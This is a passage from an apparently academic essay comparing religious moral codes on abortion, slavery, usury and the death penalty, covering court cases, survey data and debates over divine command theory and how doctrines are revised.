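The table compares three of their codes with that of Theravada Buddhism, the main form of Buddhism in Sri Lanka and Thailand. Rabbis have developed rabbinic law from the Hebrew Bible and the Talmud, a vast record of earlier rabbis' debates. Sunni jurists, who belong to the larger branch of Islam, work from the Quran and reports of what Muhammad said and did.

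| | Catholic teaching | Rabbinic law | Sunni law | Theravada Buddhism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion when the woman's life is at risk | Always wrong if direct, but she may have treatment that kills the fetus as a side effect | A duty, until most of the child has emerged | Most modern scholars allow it at any stage | Breaks the precept against killing, though many Buddhists accept it as the lesser evil |
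| Alcohol | Allowed in moderation, and priests use wine at Mass | Allowed, and families bless the Sabbath over wine | Forbidden | Lay people undertake to avoid it |
| Divorce | Nobody can dissolve a valid, consummated marriage between baptised people | Allowed, by a document the husband gives his wife | Allowed, though more easily for husbands than for wives | No religious rule for lay people |
| Leaving the faith | A grave sin that brings excommunication | A sin, but the person is still a Jew | Classical jurists prescribed death, at least for men; many modern scholars disagree | No penalty, and monks may leave their order when they like |

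Lay Buddhists take on the precepts as a form of training, not as commands of a god, and they regard the Buddha as a teacher who discovered what leads to suffering, not as a lawgiver. The other codes rest only partly on divine commands. Rabbis added rules on their own authority, Sunni jurists extended the Quran's rules by analogy, and Catholic authorities think that anyone can know by reason that abortion is wrong.

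Some of these differences may not be real conflicts. Rabbis think most of the commandments in the Hebrew Bible apply only to Jews, and according to the Quran (5:48), God gave each community its own law. A God who wanted Muslims to avoid wine and Jews to bless the Sabbath over it would not be contradicting himself. Abortion is harder to explain this way, because Catholic authorities hold that it is wrong for everyone.

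### Abortion in Catholic and rabbinic teaching

In November 2009, a woman eleven weeks pregnant was in a Catholic hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, with dangerously high blood pressure in her lungs. Her doctors believed she would almost certainly die if the pregnancy continued. Sister Margaret McBride, a nun on the hospital's ethics committee, approved an abortion, and the woman survived. The local bishop, Thomas Olmsted, later announced that McBride had incurred excommunication. Rabbinic law would have required the doctors to perform the abortion.

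Pope John Paul II set out the Catholic position in *Evangelium Vitae* (1995), a letter on the value of human life. He concedes that the Bible never discusses deliberate abortion, but argues that it shows such respect for unborn children that "You shall not kill" applies to them too. He cites God's words to the prophet Jeremiah, "Before I formed you in the womb I knew you." He also argues that Christians have condemned abortion since the first century and that natural law forbids it. He concludes that because the fetus is innocent, nobody may kill it, even to save its mother.

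Doctors may still treat the mother in ways that happen to end the pregnancy. If she has cancer of the womb, for example, a surgeon may remove the womb, because the fetus's death does nothing to cure the cancer. This distinction is hard to apply. The theologian M. Therese Lysaught, whom the Phoenix hospital consulted, concluded that its doctors had not performed a direct abortion, but Olmsted disagreed.

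In Exodus 21:22–23, men who are fighting hit a pregnant woman and she miscarries. The man responsible pays a fine if no further harm follows, but is put to death if it does. The rabbis took the further harm to be the woman's death, and inferred that killing a fetus is not the same as killing a person. Early Christians mostly read the passage in a Greek translation, in which the man pays a fine if the fetus is not yet fully formed and is put to death if it is.

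In the Mishnah (Ohalot 7:6), a law collection from about 200 AD, the rabbis applied their view to childbirth. If a woman's labour threatens her life, those attending her must cut up the fetus and remove it, because her life comes first. Once most of the child has emerged, they may not touch it, since nobody may sacrifice one person's life for another's.

Later rabbis explained this rule in different ways. Rashi, an eleventh-century commentator, wrote that a fetus that has not yet emerged is not a person. Maimonides, a century later, compared the fetus to someone chasing the woman to kill her, whom a bystander may kill to save her. Rashi's explanation might allow abortion for reasons less serious than a threat to the woman's life, while Maimonides's seems not to. In the 1970s two leading Orthodox rabbis disagreed about aborting fetuses with Tay-Sachs disease, which usually kills children before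 they are five. Eliezer Waldenberg allowed abortion as late as the seventh month, but Moshe Feinstein considered it a form of murder.

The bishops and the rabbis disagree partly about when a human being gains a full right to life, and partly about whether a fetus that endangers its mother counts as a threat she may defend herself against. No discovery about embryos would settle this dispute. On the second point, John Paul II denied that anyone could ever regard a fetus as an aggressor, while Maimonides wrote nearly the opposite.

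### Jewish plaintiffs in American courts

In June 2022 the United States Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had guaranteed a right to abortion, and several states then banned it almost completely. Indiana's ban has exceptions for rape, incest and serious danger to the woman's life or physical health. That September, civil liberties lawyers sued the state on behalf of several anonymous residents and the Indiana group Hoosier Jews for Choice. According to Religion News Service, the plaintiffs argue that in Jewish teaching a fetus becomes a living person only at birth, and that Jewish law also protects the mother's mental health. Their dispute with the state is therefore mostly about dangers that the exceptions do not cover.

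The suit relies on a 2015 Indiana law that limits when the state may substantially burden a person's religious practice. The ACLU of Indiana (2026), which brought the case, reports that a judge temporarily blocked the state from enforcing the ban against the plaintiffs, that Indiana's Supreme Court let that order stand in December 2024, and that a county court made the protection permanent in March 2026. The Supreme Court's vote was three to two, according to the Miami Herald. The protection covers anyone whose religious beliefs would direct them to seek an abortion that the state bans, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Indiana Supreme Court to hear religious freedom case*. The original plaintiffs included Muslims as well as Jews.

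The state appealed, and the Supreme Court heard the case on 10 September 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Indiana Supreme Court hears Jewish religious freedom challenge to abortion ban* describes the arguments. Kenneth Falk, for the plaintiffs, asked why the state allowed exceptions for secular reasons but not for religious ones. James Barta, for the state, answered that religious freedom had never included a right to destroy human life, "any more than a right to abusively punish children". He also called the case hypothetical, because none of the plaintiffs was seeking an abortion. Law360's *Indiana Justices Probe Timing Of Religious Abortion Suit* reports that the justices repeatedly asked whether the case was ready for a ruling. They do not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

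Barta's comparison with punishing children assumes that a fetus has the same moral standing as a child, which the plaintiffs' religion denies. Falk also simplified when he told the court that in Jewish law human life begins with the first breath. The Mishnah protects a child that has mostly emerged from the womb, and Orthodox scholars disagree about when abortion is allowed.

A similar suit in Kentucky has taken a different course. In 2022 three Jewish women argued that the state's abortion ban violated their religious freedom and exposed them to prosecution if they used in vitro fertilisation, which often produces more embryos than a couple needs. In June 2024 Judge Brian Edwards ruled that they lacked standing, or enough of a personal stake to sue, as OPB's *Kentucky judge throws out Jewish mothers' lawsuit challenging the state's abortion ban* (2024) reports. An appeal court partly reversed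 this in July 2025, allowing one of the women, Jessica Kalb, to continue. She had nine frozen embryos, according to WKYU's *Jewish Louisvillian allowed to sue over Kentucky’s near-total abortion ban* (2025). On 1 May 2026 Edwards ruled for the women. Sobel (2026), one of the three, explains in *This case is about the right to build a life* that he found the state's definition of a "human being" as beginning at fertilisation too vague to be constitutional.

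Vagueness is a defect in how a law is written, so that ruling did not depend on whether Jewish or Catholic teaching about embryos is correct. American judges try not to decide such questions. In a religious freedom case, they ask whether a belief is sincere, whether the law burdens it and whether the state has a strong enough reason for the burden. This approach helps people with different codes live under one government, but it gives no guidance to a doctor who wants to know whether an abortion is wrong. It is also not entirely neutral, because the strength of the state's reason depends on how much a fetus matters.

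### Christians in different countries

Members of one religion can disagree as sharply as bishops and rabbis do. Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2026), in *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens*, report what people in 25 countries think of nine kinds of behaviour: extramarital affairs, marijuana, gambling, pornography, abortion, homosexuality, alcohol, divorce and contraception. The figures come from the Pew Research Center's 2025 international survey, except that some of those for the United States, including the ones on homosexuality, come from a separate poll of 8,937 adults that May. People could call each behaviour morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. (The American questions used "morally wrong" instead of "morally unacceptable".)

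The table gives the percentage in selected countries who consider five of these behaviours unacceptable.

| Country | Abortion | Contraception | Divorce | Alcohol | Affairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 5 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 77 |
| France | 11 | 2 | 6 | 20 | 53 |
| Italy | 28 | 5 | 12 | 33 | 67 |
| Poland | 32 | 11 | 16 | 22 | 80 |
| United States | 47 | 8 | 23 | 16 | 90 |
| Turkey | 51 | 18 | 17 | 54 | 92 |
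| Brazil | 73 | 18 | 21 | 32 | 77 |
| Nigeria | 86 | 47 | 55 | 56 | 83 |
| Indonesia | 93 | 28 | 45 | 83 | 92 |

Only 7% of Swedish Christians say abortion is morally unacceptable, while most American Christians say it is wrong. In France and the other European countries surveyed, the share of Christians who call it unacceptable falls between Sweden's 7% and Spain's 40%. Muslims differ as widely, with 93% in Indonesia and a third in Israel calling abortion unacceptable. Very few people in Italy or Poland object to contraception, although most people in both countries are at least nominally Catholic and Pope Paul VI condemned contraception in 1968.

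Where people live seems to matter a great deal to their moral views. In Brazil and South Africa, most people with no religion think abortion is wrong, but in Europe only about a tenth or fewer do. Catholics and Protestants in the same country usually give similar answers. In Canada, for instance, 15% of Catholics and 16% of Protestants consider divorce unacceptable. The Pew Research Center did find some gaps, such as in the United States, where 59% of Protestants say homosexuality is wrong, compared with 34% of Catholics.

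These figures measure what people believe, not what their codes require. A Swedish Lutheran who accepts abortion may belong to a church that accepts it too, whereas an Italian Catholic who uses contraception is probably ignoring her bishops. The survey can't separate these cases. It also had no question about the reason for an abortion, so it doesn't show what people would want done when a woman might die. Widespread dissent doesn't prove a code wrong, either. A bishop could say that prosperous Europeans have stopped listening, and a reformer could say that the dissenters have understood their religion better than the bishops have.

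The figures cast doubt on the common assumption that knowing someone's religion is enough to know their morals. If believers took their views mainly from one shared code, Christians in Stockholm and Chicago would probably agree more than they do.

### Do unbelievers have duties?

Disagreement among believers makes it hard to find out what God has commanded. A theory that makes duties depend on God's commands also has trouble explaining the duties of people who don't think they have received any. Suppose Kant's borrower has considered the case for God carefully, found it unconvincing and made no mistake in his reasoning. He surely still has a duty not to make a false promise. But Adams holds that a command does not exist until God has communicated it to the people it is meant for, and it is not obvious that God has communicated anything to this borrower.

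In *The moral obligations of reasonable non-believers* (2009), Morriston imagines that you find a note asking you to leave your car unlocked with the key in the ignition, so that the writer can borrow it. You may have an obligation to do so if the note is from your spouse, but you clearly have none if it is unsigned and you don't recognise the handwriting. Similarly, an unbeliever who came across the message "Do not steal" would not be bound by it unless they knew that it came from God.

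Matthew Flannagan, a theologian from New Zealand, replies with a different kind of sign. A man walking to the beach comes to a locked gate with the notice "private property, do not enter". He doesn't know who owns the land, but he knows the notice has authority over him, so he has to obey it. C. Stephen Evans gives a similar example of a hiker lost near the border between Iraq and Iran, who sees signs forbidding anyone to leave the path. The hiker can reasonably believe he has to stay on it without knowing which government put up the signs.

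Evans concludes that recognising a duty is different from being able to explain it. God could use conscience to show unbelievers what they must do, and they could feel bound by the duty without knowing its source. Adams takes much the same view.

The Irish legal scholar John Danaher defends Morriston's objection. In *In Defence of the Epistemological Objection to Divine Command Theory*, he compares moral duties to organic food. A shopper can see that something is a carrot, but can't tell that it is organic without knowing how the farmer grew it. Similarly, if a moral duty is a requirement that comes from God, an unbeliever may recognise the requirement but not that it is a moral one. Danaher adds that signs resembling commands are easy to fake, since preachers and politicians have often passed off their own wishes as God's.

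The organic food example is not quite fair to Adams, who compares wrongness with water, which people could recognise without knowing its formula. But Danaher also points out that a carrot is organic whether or not it has a label, while on Adams's theory a duty does not exist until God has communicated it. The dispute then depends on whether a pang of conscience counts as a communication. Wielenberg has argued that causing someone to believe they have a duty is not the same as commanding them to do it. This seems right for ordinary commands, since a hypnotist who makes a man feel that he must not smoke has not ordered him to stop.

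Wielenberg has since used the defenders' reply against them. If duties require only that people can recognise a requirement as having authority over them, people who can't recognise this have no duties. In *Divine command theory and psychopathy*, Wielenberg (2020) argues that some psychopaths lack this ability. Psychologists often describe psychopaths as knowing the rules but not feeling bound by them. One knocked out a petrol station attendant and explained that he hadn't wanted to go home for his wallet to pay for some beer. On Adams's theory, the man may have done nothing wrong, which is hard to believe.

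Flannagan (2021), in *The Psychopath Objection to Divine Command Theory*, answers that "obligation" has two senses. In 2015 police in Auckland shot dead David Cerven, an unarmed man who had told them he was armed and appeared to draw a gun. In the objective sense the police acted wrongly, because they killed an unarmed man, but in the other sense they did not, because they had good reason to think he was armed. Flannagan thinks that people's ability to recognise a duty affects only whether they deserve blame, so a psychopath can have an objective duty even if he can't grasp it.

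This distinction is sound, and Adams treats a sincere belief that an act was right as an excuse for doing wrong. But for Adams, communication is a condition on having the duty, not just on deserving blame. If Flannagan drops that condition, he can keep duties for psychopaths and unbelievers, but he loses some of what made commands attractive, because a person can then have a duty without anyone having actually put a demand to them. Wielenberg (2023), in *The Psychopath Challenge to Divine Command Theory*, maintains that the objection is still serious for Adams, Evans and Craig.

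The appeal to conscience works best for duties that nearly everyone recognises. An atheist's conscience will usually tell him not to murder or steal, so God might have used it to inform him of those duties. But Olmsted and McBride each presumably followed their conscience in Phoenix, and if God was speaking to both of them, at least one misunderstood. Where consciences disagree, unbelievers cannot tell whose conscience God has informed, and believers are not obviously better off.

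### Believers' own opinions and God's

In 2009, the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues published *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric than estimates of other people's beliefs*, which describes seven studies of how believers, mostly American Christians, decide what God thinks. In the surveys, people gave their own opinions on subjects such as abortion and the death penalty, then estimated the opinions of God, the average American and public figures such as Bill Gates. Their own opinions generally matched those they attributed to God more closely than those they attributed to other people.

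Believers might have taken their opinions from God, so Epley and colleagues also tried to change those opinions. In one experiment, people read arguments meant to persuade them for or against affirmative action, the policy of favouring disadvantaged groups in hiring or admissions. In another, participants wrote and delivered a speech about the death penalty that either agreed or disagreed with their own view, since arguing for a position tends to draw people towards it. When participants changed their minds, their estimates of God's opinion also changed, and by more than their estimates of other people's opinions. In the last study, brain scans showed that people's brain activity when thinking about God's beliefs was more like their activity when thinking about their own beliefs than when thinking about the average American's.

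The experiments are the strongest evidence because participants learned nothing new about God between the argument and the questionnaire. They don't show that God has no opinions, or that a scholar who studies a scripture for years finds only what she already believed. People filling in a questionnaire have to answer quickly, and their own view is the easiest place to start.

A bishop could reasonably say that these results are a good reason to rely on a church's teaching instead of private conviction. But anyone who does so must decide which church or school of law to trust, and can't settle this by consulting the codes, because each tradition endorses its own code. Historical evidence that one revelation is genuine might help in principle, but historians have not agreed on any. If she asks which code seems wisest and most humane, she relies on her own moral judgement to find out what God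 has commanded, even if God's command makes an act a duty.

### What the codes have in common

A more hopeful reply is that religious codes mostly agree. Every code in the first table condemns Kant's borrower. The Hebrew Bible, which Christians share, forbids lying and cheating (Leviticus 19:11), the Quran requires believers to keep their agreements (5:1), and Buddhists undertake not to speak falsely.

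In 1993 religious leaders from many traditions endorsed a declaration called *Towards a Global Ethic* at the Parliament of the World's Religions in Chicago. The Swiss Catholic theologian Hans Küng had drafted it, leaving God out of the text so that Buddhists could sign it. The declaration begins with the principle that everyone should treat every human being humanely, and with the golden rule, that people should treat others as they would want to be treated. From these it derives four commitments: to non-violence and respect for life, to a just economic order, to tolerance and truthfulness, and to equal rights and partnership between men and women.

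The signatories wanted to agree, so their agreement is not strong evidence of what their codes have taught. For most of their history, for example, few of those codes gave women equal rights. Anthropologists' descriptions of how people live are better evidence. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched such records from 60 societies around the world for seven kinds of behaviour that help people cooperate: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property.

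They found 962 passages that showed whether people regarded one of these behaviours as good or bad, and in 961 of them (99.9%) people regarded it as good. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people could admire a man for openly stealing from others because it showed that he was not afraid of them. Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most of the societies, and they were about equally common in every region. In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry searched the records of another 196 societies by computer for words connected with the same behaviours, and got broadly similar results.

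The study is good evidence against the idea that morality varies without limit, but it has two weaknesses. Curry and colleagues searched only for behaviour that their theory predicted people would approve of, so they could not have discovered how much the societies disagreed about everything else. They also counted approval of general kinds of act, so two peoples who both praise bravery and helping the group would count as agreeing, even if they show these virtues by raiding each other's villages.

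These shared rules give divine command theory some support. If God speaks through conscience, one would expect people everywhere to recognise some of the same duties. But one would expect the same rules if there were no God, because people who cooperate do better than people who don't. Curry and colleagues explain the rules this way.

Agreement on broad principles rarely settles the cases people argue about. The Global Ethic does not mention abortion, and Catholic bishops and rabbis can both endorse its commitment to respect for life while disagreeing about whose life takes priority. The golden rule does not settle the matter either. In 1975 the English philosopher R. M. Hare, John Hare's father, argued that most people are glad that nobody aborted them, so they should not abort others without a good reason. But most people are equally glad that their parents conceived them, and few conclude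 that couples have a duty to conceive as many children as they can. Hare accepted that his argument also gave people some reason to conceive children. Someone who finds that absurd will probably say that the rule applies only to those who already exist as persons, but the bishops and the rabbis disagree about whether a fetus is a person.

Shared principles can still narrow a dispute. A bishop and a rabbi at the hospital in Phoenix would have agreed that the woman's life was precious, that the fetus had some worth and that her doctors should do everything they could to save both. They would have had no disagreement if the doctors could have kept her alive until the child could survive outside the womb. But she was only eleven weeks pregnant and the doctors could not do this, so the bishop and the rabbi would have given them opposite instructions.

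## Moral rules that came to look wrong

In 1866 the Holy Office, the Vatican department responsible for doctrine, ruled that slavery was not in itself contrary to natural or divine law. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV asked for pardon in the Church's name for its long toleration of slavery. So even someone who accepts one religious code may find that its authorities once allowed what they now condemn. Either the authorities were mistaken one of those times, or whether a practice is right can change over time.

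### Slavery and the Bible

Leviticus 25:44–46 lets Israelites buy slaves from neighboring peoples and pass them on to their children. Under Exodus 21:20–21, a master deserves punishment if he beats a slave to death on the spot, but not if the slave survives for a day or two, because the slave is his property. In the New Testament, Ephesians 6:5 tells slaves to obey their masters, and Paul sends the slave Onesimus back to his owner, Philemon, but asks Philemon to treat him as a brother.

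Americans who defended slavery before the Civil War relied heavily on these passages. Thornton Stringfellow, a Baptist minister in Virginia, argued in 1841 that God had approved of slavery in Abraham's time and written it into Israel's law, and that Jesus had never abolished it. The historian John McGreevy, writing in Commonweal, describes a Catholic priest who visited the abolitionist John Brown in jail in 1859 and cited the letter to Philemon to try to convince him that slavery was legitimate, but did not persuade him.

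Abolitionists also cited the Bible. Exodus 21:16 prescribes death for anyone who kidnaps a person to sell, and Deuteronomy 23:15 forbids handing an escaped slave back to his master. In *The Bible Against Slavery* (1837), Theodore Weld argued that American slavery was the crime condemned in Exodus. He also argued that Israel's "servants" were not slaves, which is hard to reconcile with Leviticus.

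Francis Wayland, the Baptist president of Brown University, conceded in an exchange of letters published in 1845 that the New Testament never expressly forbids slavery. But he argued that nobody can love his neighbour as himself and also own him. He thought the apostles had taught the principle and left the conclusion for later because an outright ban would have started a war between slaves and masters. His opponent, Richard Fuller, a South Carolina minister who owned slaves, replied that the apostles would not have kept quiet about a sin just because condemning it was dangerous.

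Fuller had the better case on the wording of the texts, and some abolitionists agreed. William Lloyd Garrison, the best known of them, came to believe that people should judge the Bible by reason and conscience and reject whatever failed that test. Neither side won the argument, and slavery in the United States ended only after a war. The Southern Baptist Convention, which had split from northern Baptists in 1845 because they would not appoint slaveholders as missionaries, apologised in 1995 for its defence of slavery.

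Catholic authorities moved slowly as well. Gregory XVI condemned the slave trade in 1839, but not all slave-owning. Archbishop John Hughes of New York saw no real difference between owning slaves and employing servants. In 1863 John Henry Newman, the English theologian, told a friend that he would like to see slavery gone but could not call it intrinsically evil, because then Paul would have had to order Philemon to free all his slaves at once. Leo XIII condemned slavery in 1888, the year Brazil became the last major nation to abolish it. McGreevy accuses him of "theological sleight of hand" for declaring that the Church had opposed slavery in principle all along.

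Leo XIV was more candid in *Magnifica humanitas*, a letter to the whole Church. He admits that earlier popes had sometimes legitimised the enslavement of "infidels" (quoted in Hattrup, 2026, *The apology and thank you in ‘Magnifica Humanitas’ (full quotes)*). No pope had publicly acknowledged this before, according to the Irish Examiner's *Pope makes historic apology for Holy See’s own role in legitimising slavery*. Leo presents the change as growth in understanding. He writes that the Church had always affirmed that God created every human being in his image, "even if it took eighteen centuries" to recognise explicitly that slavery was incompatible with this.

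### Slavery in Islamic law

The Quran also takes slavery for granted. It lets men have sex with women they own (23:5–6), but it urges owners to let slaves buy their freedom (24:33) and makes freeing a slave one way to atone for a broken oath (5:89). Muslim jurists presumed that people were free unless proven otherwise. They held that a person could lawfully become a slave only by being born to a slave or by being captured as a non-Muslim in war.

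In 1855, when people in Mecca heard that the Ottoman sultan was about to ban the slave trade, a leading scholar there declared the ban contrary to holy law, and a revolt broke out. The Ottomans banned the trade in Africans two years later but exempted the region around Mecca.

Ahmad Bey, the ruler of Tunis, abolished slavery in 1846, under some pressure from the British consul. He told his jurists that most owners did not treat their slaves as the law required, that many Africans for sale were probably Muslims whom nobody could lawfully have enslaved, and that slaves were fleeing to foreign consulates for protection. He did not tell them that the Quran was wrong. The leading jurists agreed with him. They could do so without revising the law itself, because Islamic law allows a ruler to restrict something that is merely permitted if the public interest requires it. Saudi Arabia abolished slavery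 in 1962, and Mauritania, the last country to do so, in 1981.

The drawback of this method is that the old permission remains in the books. In 2014 the Islamic State enslaved thousands of Yazidi women and girls in northern Iraq and announced that it was reviving a lawful practice. More than 120 Muslim scholars replied in an open letter that Islam now forbids slavery because Muslims had abolished it by universal consensus. This is a serious argument, since consensus is a recognised source of Islamic law, but it implies that the prohibition is less than two centuries old.

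### Lending at interest

The Hebrew Bible forbids Israelites to charge each other interest but lets them charge foreigners (Deuteronomy 23:19–20), and Jesus tells his followers to lend "expecting nothing in return" (Luke 6:35). The medieval Church enforced the ban on everyone. In 1179 a council denied usurers communion and Christian burial, and another in 1311–12 said that anyone who stubbornly denied that usury was a sin should be punished as a heretic.

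Aquinas also offered an argument from reason. Some things, such as a house, can be used without being used up, so the owner can charge rent and still get the house back. But using wine means drinking it, so a seller who charged for the wine and again for its use would be charging twice. He thought money was like wine, since people use it by spending it.

The last major statement of the ban on usury is Benedict XIV's *Vix pervenit* (1745). He writes that a borrower owes only as much as he received, and that any further gain the lender claims simply for the loan is usury, and therefore a sin. It is no excuse that the gain is small, that the borrower is rich, or that he uses the money productively.

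Benedict also allowed payments on other grounds, which theologians called extrinsic titles, such as a loss the lender suffered or a profit he missed because his money was away. In the 1830s Vatican officials told priests not to trouble penitents who charged the legal rate of interest. The Church's 1917 code of law repeated that a loan in itself gives no right to profit, but permitted lenders to charge the legal rate unless it was clearly excessive.

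John Noonan, an American Catholic judge and historian, argued in *A Church That Can and Cannot Change* (2005) that the Church had reversed its teaching on usury, slavery and religious freedom. The American cardinal Avery Dulles denied all three reversals in *Development or Reversal?*, his review of the book for First Things. He said that the biblical ban on usury had protected the destitute from the rich, and that moralists refined it when lenders began to finance trade and industry. The Church still condemns usury, he added, "in the sense of the exaction of unjust or exorbitant interest".

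Benedict did not use the word that way, because he said that even moderate interest was usury. But Dulles's defence doesn't need the redefinition. Once anyone with savings can invest them, nearly every lender gives up a profit by lending, and so has one of the grounds that Benedict accepted for charging interest. The rule could then be the same as in 1745 and almost never apply. Benedict did warn readers not to assume that such grounds were always present, and modern banking would probably have surprised him. Even so, the explanation identifies a real change in how people use money.

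### The death penalty in the Catechism

In Genesis 9:6, God tells Noah, "Whoever sheds human blood, by humans shall their blood be shed." Paul writes that a ruler "does not bear the sword for nothing" (Romans 13:4). Aquinas compared executing a dangerous criminal to cutting off a diseased limb. In the early thirteenth century, Innocent III required members of a dissident movement who wanted to rejoin the Church to affirm that the state could put criminals to death without mortal sin. The popes executed criminals in their own territory until 1870.

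John Paul II narrowed the permission for executions in the 1997 revision of the Catechism, the official summary of Catholic teaching. The revised text allowed them only if they were the only practicable way to protect people from an attacker, and added that such cases were "very rare, if not practically non-existent".

In 2018 Pope Francis removed even that exception. The new text, published by the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith (2018), gives three reasons: people increasingly recognise that criminals keep their dignity, views on the purpose of punishment have changed, and prisons now protect the public without depriving prisoners of the chance to reform. It concludes that the death penalty is "inadmissible" because it attacks "the inviolability and dignity of the person".

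The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Letter to the Bishops* (2018) says that the new teaching on the death penalty does not contradict earlier teaching, since earlier popes lived when it was harder to stop a criminal from offending again. This explanation fits the argument about prisons, which would still allow executions where there is no secure prison, but the argument about dignity rules them out everywhere. If murderers keep their dignity now, they presumably kept it in 1210, so Innocent III was wrong to require anyone to say that executing them could be blameless. The American philosopher Edward Feser and other Catholic critics have pressed this point, and the letter does not really answer it.

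Leo XIV has kept the new teaching on the death penalty. In April 2026, in his *Video Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, he congratulated Illinois on fifteen years without capital punishment and offered support to people working to abolish it elsewhere. On 10 October, two days after the US Defense Department announced it would livestream an execution by firing squad, he again called capital punishment inadmissible, according to Fortune's *Pope says death penalty is 'inadmissible'* (2026). His secretary of state, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, described the Church's position as "total opposition".

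### Four ways to revise a rule

Catholics usually explain such changes as the development of doctrine. Vincent of Lérins, a fifth-century monk, compared this to a child's body growing into an adult's while remaining the same body. Newman turned the idea into a full theory in 1845. It needs a limit, though, or any change would count as development. The natural law theorist Grisez says in *Christian Moral Principles* that simply contradicting an earlier teaching does not develop it. Catholics can also point out that not every teaching has the same authority. Catholic Answers' *Understanding the Catechism Revision on the Death Penalty* notes that the Catechism as a whole is not infallible, which is one reason a pope can revise it.

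Others say that God made a concession to the people of the time. When Pharisees asked Jesus why Moses had allowed divorce, he said it was because their hearts were hard (Matthew 19:8). Maimonides used the same idea to explain why God told the Israelites to sacrifice animals, since people who knew no other kind of worship could not have given it up all at once. Wayland's account of the apostles is similar. But God banned idols even though people were very fond of them, and it is not obvious why he could not have banned slavery at the time too. Leviticus also doesn't describe the permission to buy slaves as temporary. Readers seem to identify it as a concession because they already think slavery is wrong.

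Muslim jurists have a more formal method, called abrogation, in which a later verse replaces the ruling of an earlier one. The standard example is wine. One verse says it has some benefit but more harm (2:219), a later one tells believers not to pray while drunk (4:43), and a third tells them to avoid it altogether (5:90).

Mahmoud Mohamed Taha, a Sudanese engineer and religious reformer, proposed in 1967 to reverse the traditional doctrine of abrogation, so that the Quran's earlier verses would override later ones. The verses from Muhammad's early years in Mecca mostly address all human beings and stress freedom and equality. Those from his later years in Medina, where he governed a community, include most of the detailed rules on war, women and slaves. Taha held that the Meccan verses contain Islam's permanent message. He believed that God had postponed this message because people in the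 seventh century were not ready for it, and that the time had come to put it into effect. The Sudanese government hanged him for apostasy in January 1985.

Taha's student Abdullahi An-Na'im, a legal scholar, worked out the consequences in *Toward an Islamic Reformation* (1990). He argued that slavery was still lawful in principle under traditional Islamic law, even if modern states had banned it, and that only something like Taha's method could forbid it on Islamic grounds. Most Muslim scholars reject the method. Their objection is serious, because the later verses also come from God, and the Quran does not say that they will expire.

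Rabbis have sometimes kept a law but interpreted it so narrowly that nobody could apply it. Under Deuteronomy 21:18–21, parents may bring a stubborn and rebellious son to the elders, and the men of the town must stone him to death. The Mishnah limits this to a boy in a short period around puberty who has stolen from his father and consumed set amounts of meat and wine. Both parents must agree to accuse him. Because they have to "take hold" of him and say "this son of ours", neither may be mute, blind or missing a hand. In the Talmud, Rabbi Judah adds that the mother must have the same voice, appearance and height as the father. One opinion there is that there never was such a son and never will be, and that God gave the law so that people could earn a reward by studying it. Rabbi Jonathan disagreed, saying he had once sat on such a son's grave.

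### Does revision need an outside standard?

These examples suggest an argument that believers revise their codes by a moral standard that did not come from the codes.

1. The texts of a code permit some practice, and the code's authorities defended it for centuries.
2. The authorities now hold that the practice is wrong and read the texts accordingly.
3. The texts have not changed, and they support the old reading at least as well as the new one.
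4. So the texts alone cannot explain why the authorities now prefer the new reading.
5. The best explanation is that they came to see the practice as wrong on other grounds.
6. Therefore the revision relies on a moral standard outside the code.

Defenders of the codes usually deny the third premise. They say reformers overturned rules by appealing to more important principles already in the tradition. Jesus ranked love of God and love of neighbour above every other commandment, and Augustine taught that a reading of scripture that does not build up this love is mistaken. The earliest organised opponents of slavery in America were very religious. In 1688 four Quakers and Mennonites in Germantown, Pennsylvania, invoked the golden rule in a protest against slavery, well before most philosophers took any interest.

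The history of Catholic teaching on slavery is a good test because both sides can agree on the principle involved, that human beings are made in God's image, which comes from the first chapter of Genesis. In about 380 Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, asked in a sermon what price anyone could put on the image of God, and condemned slave-owners for claiming to own it. So the reply is right to the extent that the tradition contained what it needed to condemn slavery, and at least one of its leading theologians had seen this.

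A principle that was always there cannot explain why popes changed their minds about slavery in the nineteenth century and not in the fifth. A review of Noonan's *A Church That Can and Cannot Change* attributes the 1839 condemnation of the slave trade partly to diplomatic pressure, "not unconnected with British trade interests". Noonan himself thought that experience and empathy with slaves caused much of the change, according to an article in *America* with the same title as his book. McGreevy adds that popes and Catholic intellectuals began to speak much more about human dignity in the 1930s, in response to fascism and communism, and that Black Catholics kept asking their white colleagues why the Church had justified slavery.

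Some of the possible influences on popes' views of slavery were not moral standards. British diplomacy gave popes a reason to reconsider slavery, but their conclusions could still have come from their own principles. Listening to slaves might also have taught them facts that they could combine with what Genesis says. Yet popes had owned slaves themselves, and the cruelty of slavery was already well known. They seem to have changed how much weight they gave that cruelty compared with the authority of Paul and Aquinas, and the texts did not specify how much weight it should have.

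So the argument succeeds in showing something more modest, that revising the rule took moral judgement the texts did not settle, whether or not one calls that judgement a standard outside the code. This is a problem for anyone who claims to get all their moral knowledge from scripture, but not for Aquinas's followers, who have always held that reason can discover moral truths. It is also compatible with Adams's theory, since he could say that God forbade slavery through people's consciences long before the popes condemned it.

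### The case for keeping old rules

All this assumes that the later view is better. A traditionalist can reply that people change their minds for bad reasons as well as good ones, so a rule can come to look wrong without being wrong.

Eugenics is the best example. By the 1930s about thirty American states had laws allowing doctors to sterilise people whom officials considered unfit to have children. Many scientists and progressive reformers supported these laws. In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one. The dissenter, Pierce Butler, was the only Catholic on the court. Pius XI condemned compulsory eugenic sterilisation in 1930, in the same letter that restated the ban on contraception. Educated people at the time generally considered the Church backward on this subject, but few people today would defend the court's decision.

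Old rules may also reflect experience that nobody has written down, and a code that followed public opinion could never correct it. These are good reasons to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to change a rule, but not to reject every change, since Richard Fuller could have used them to defend slavery in 1845.

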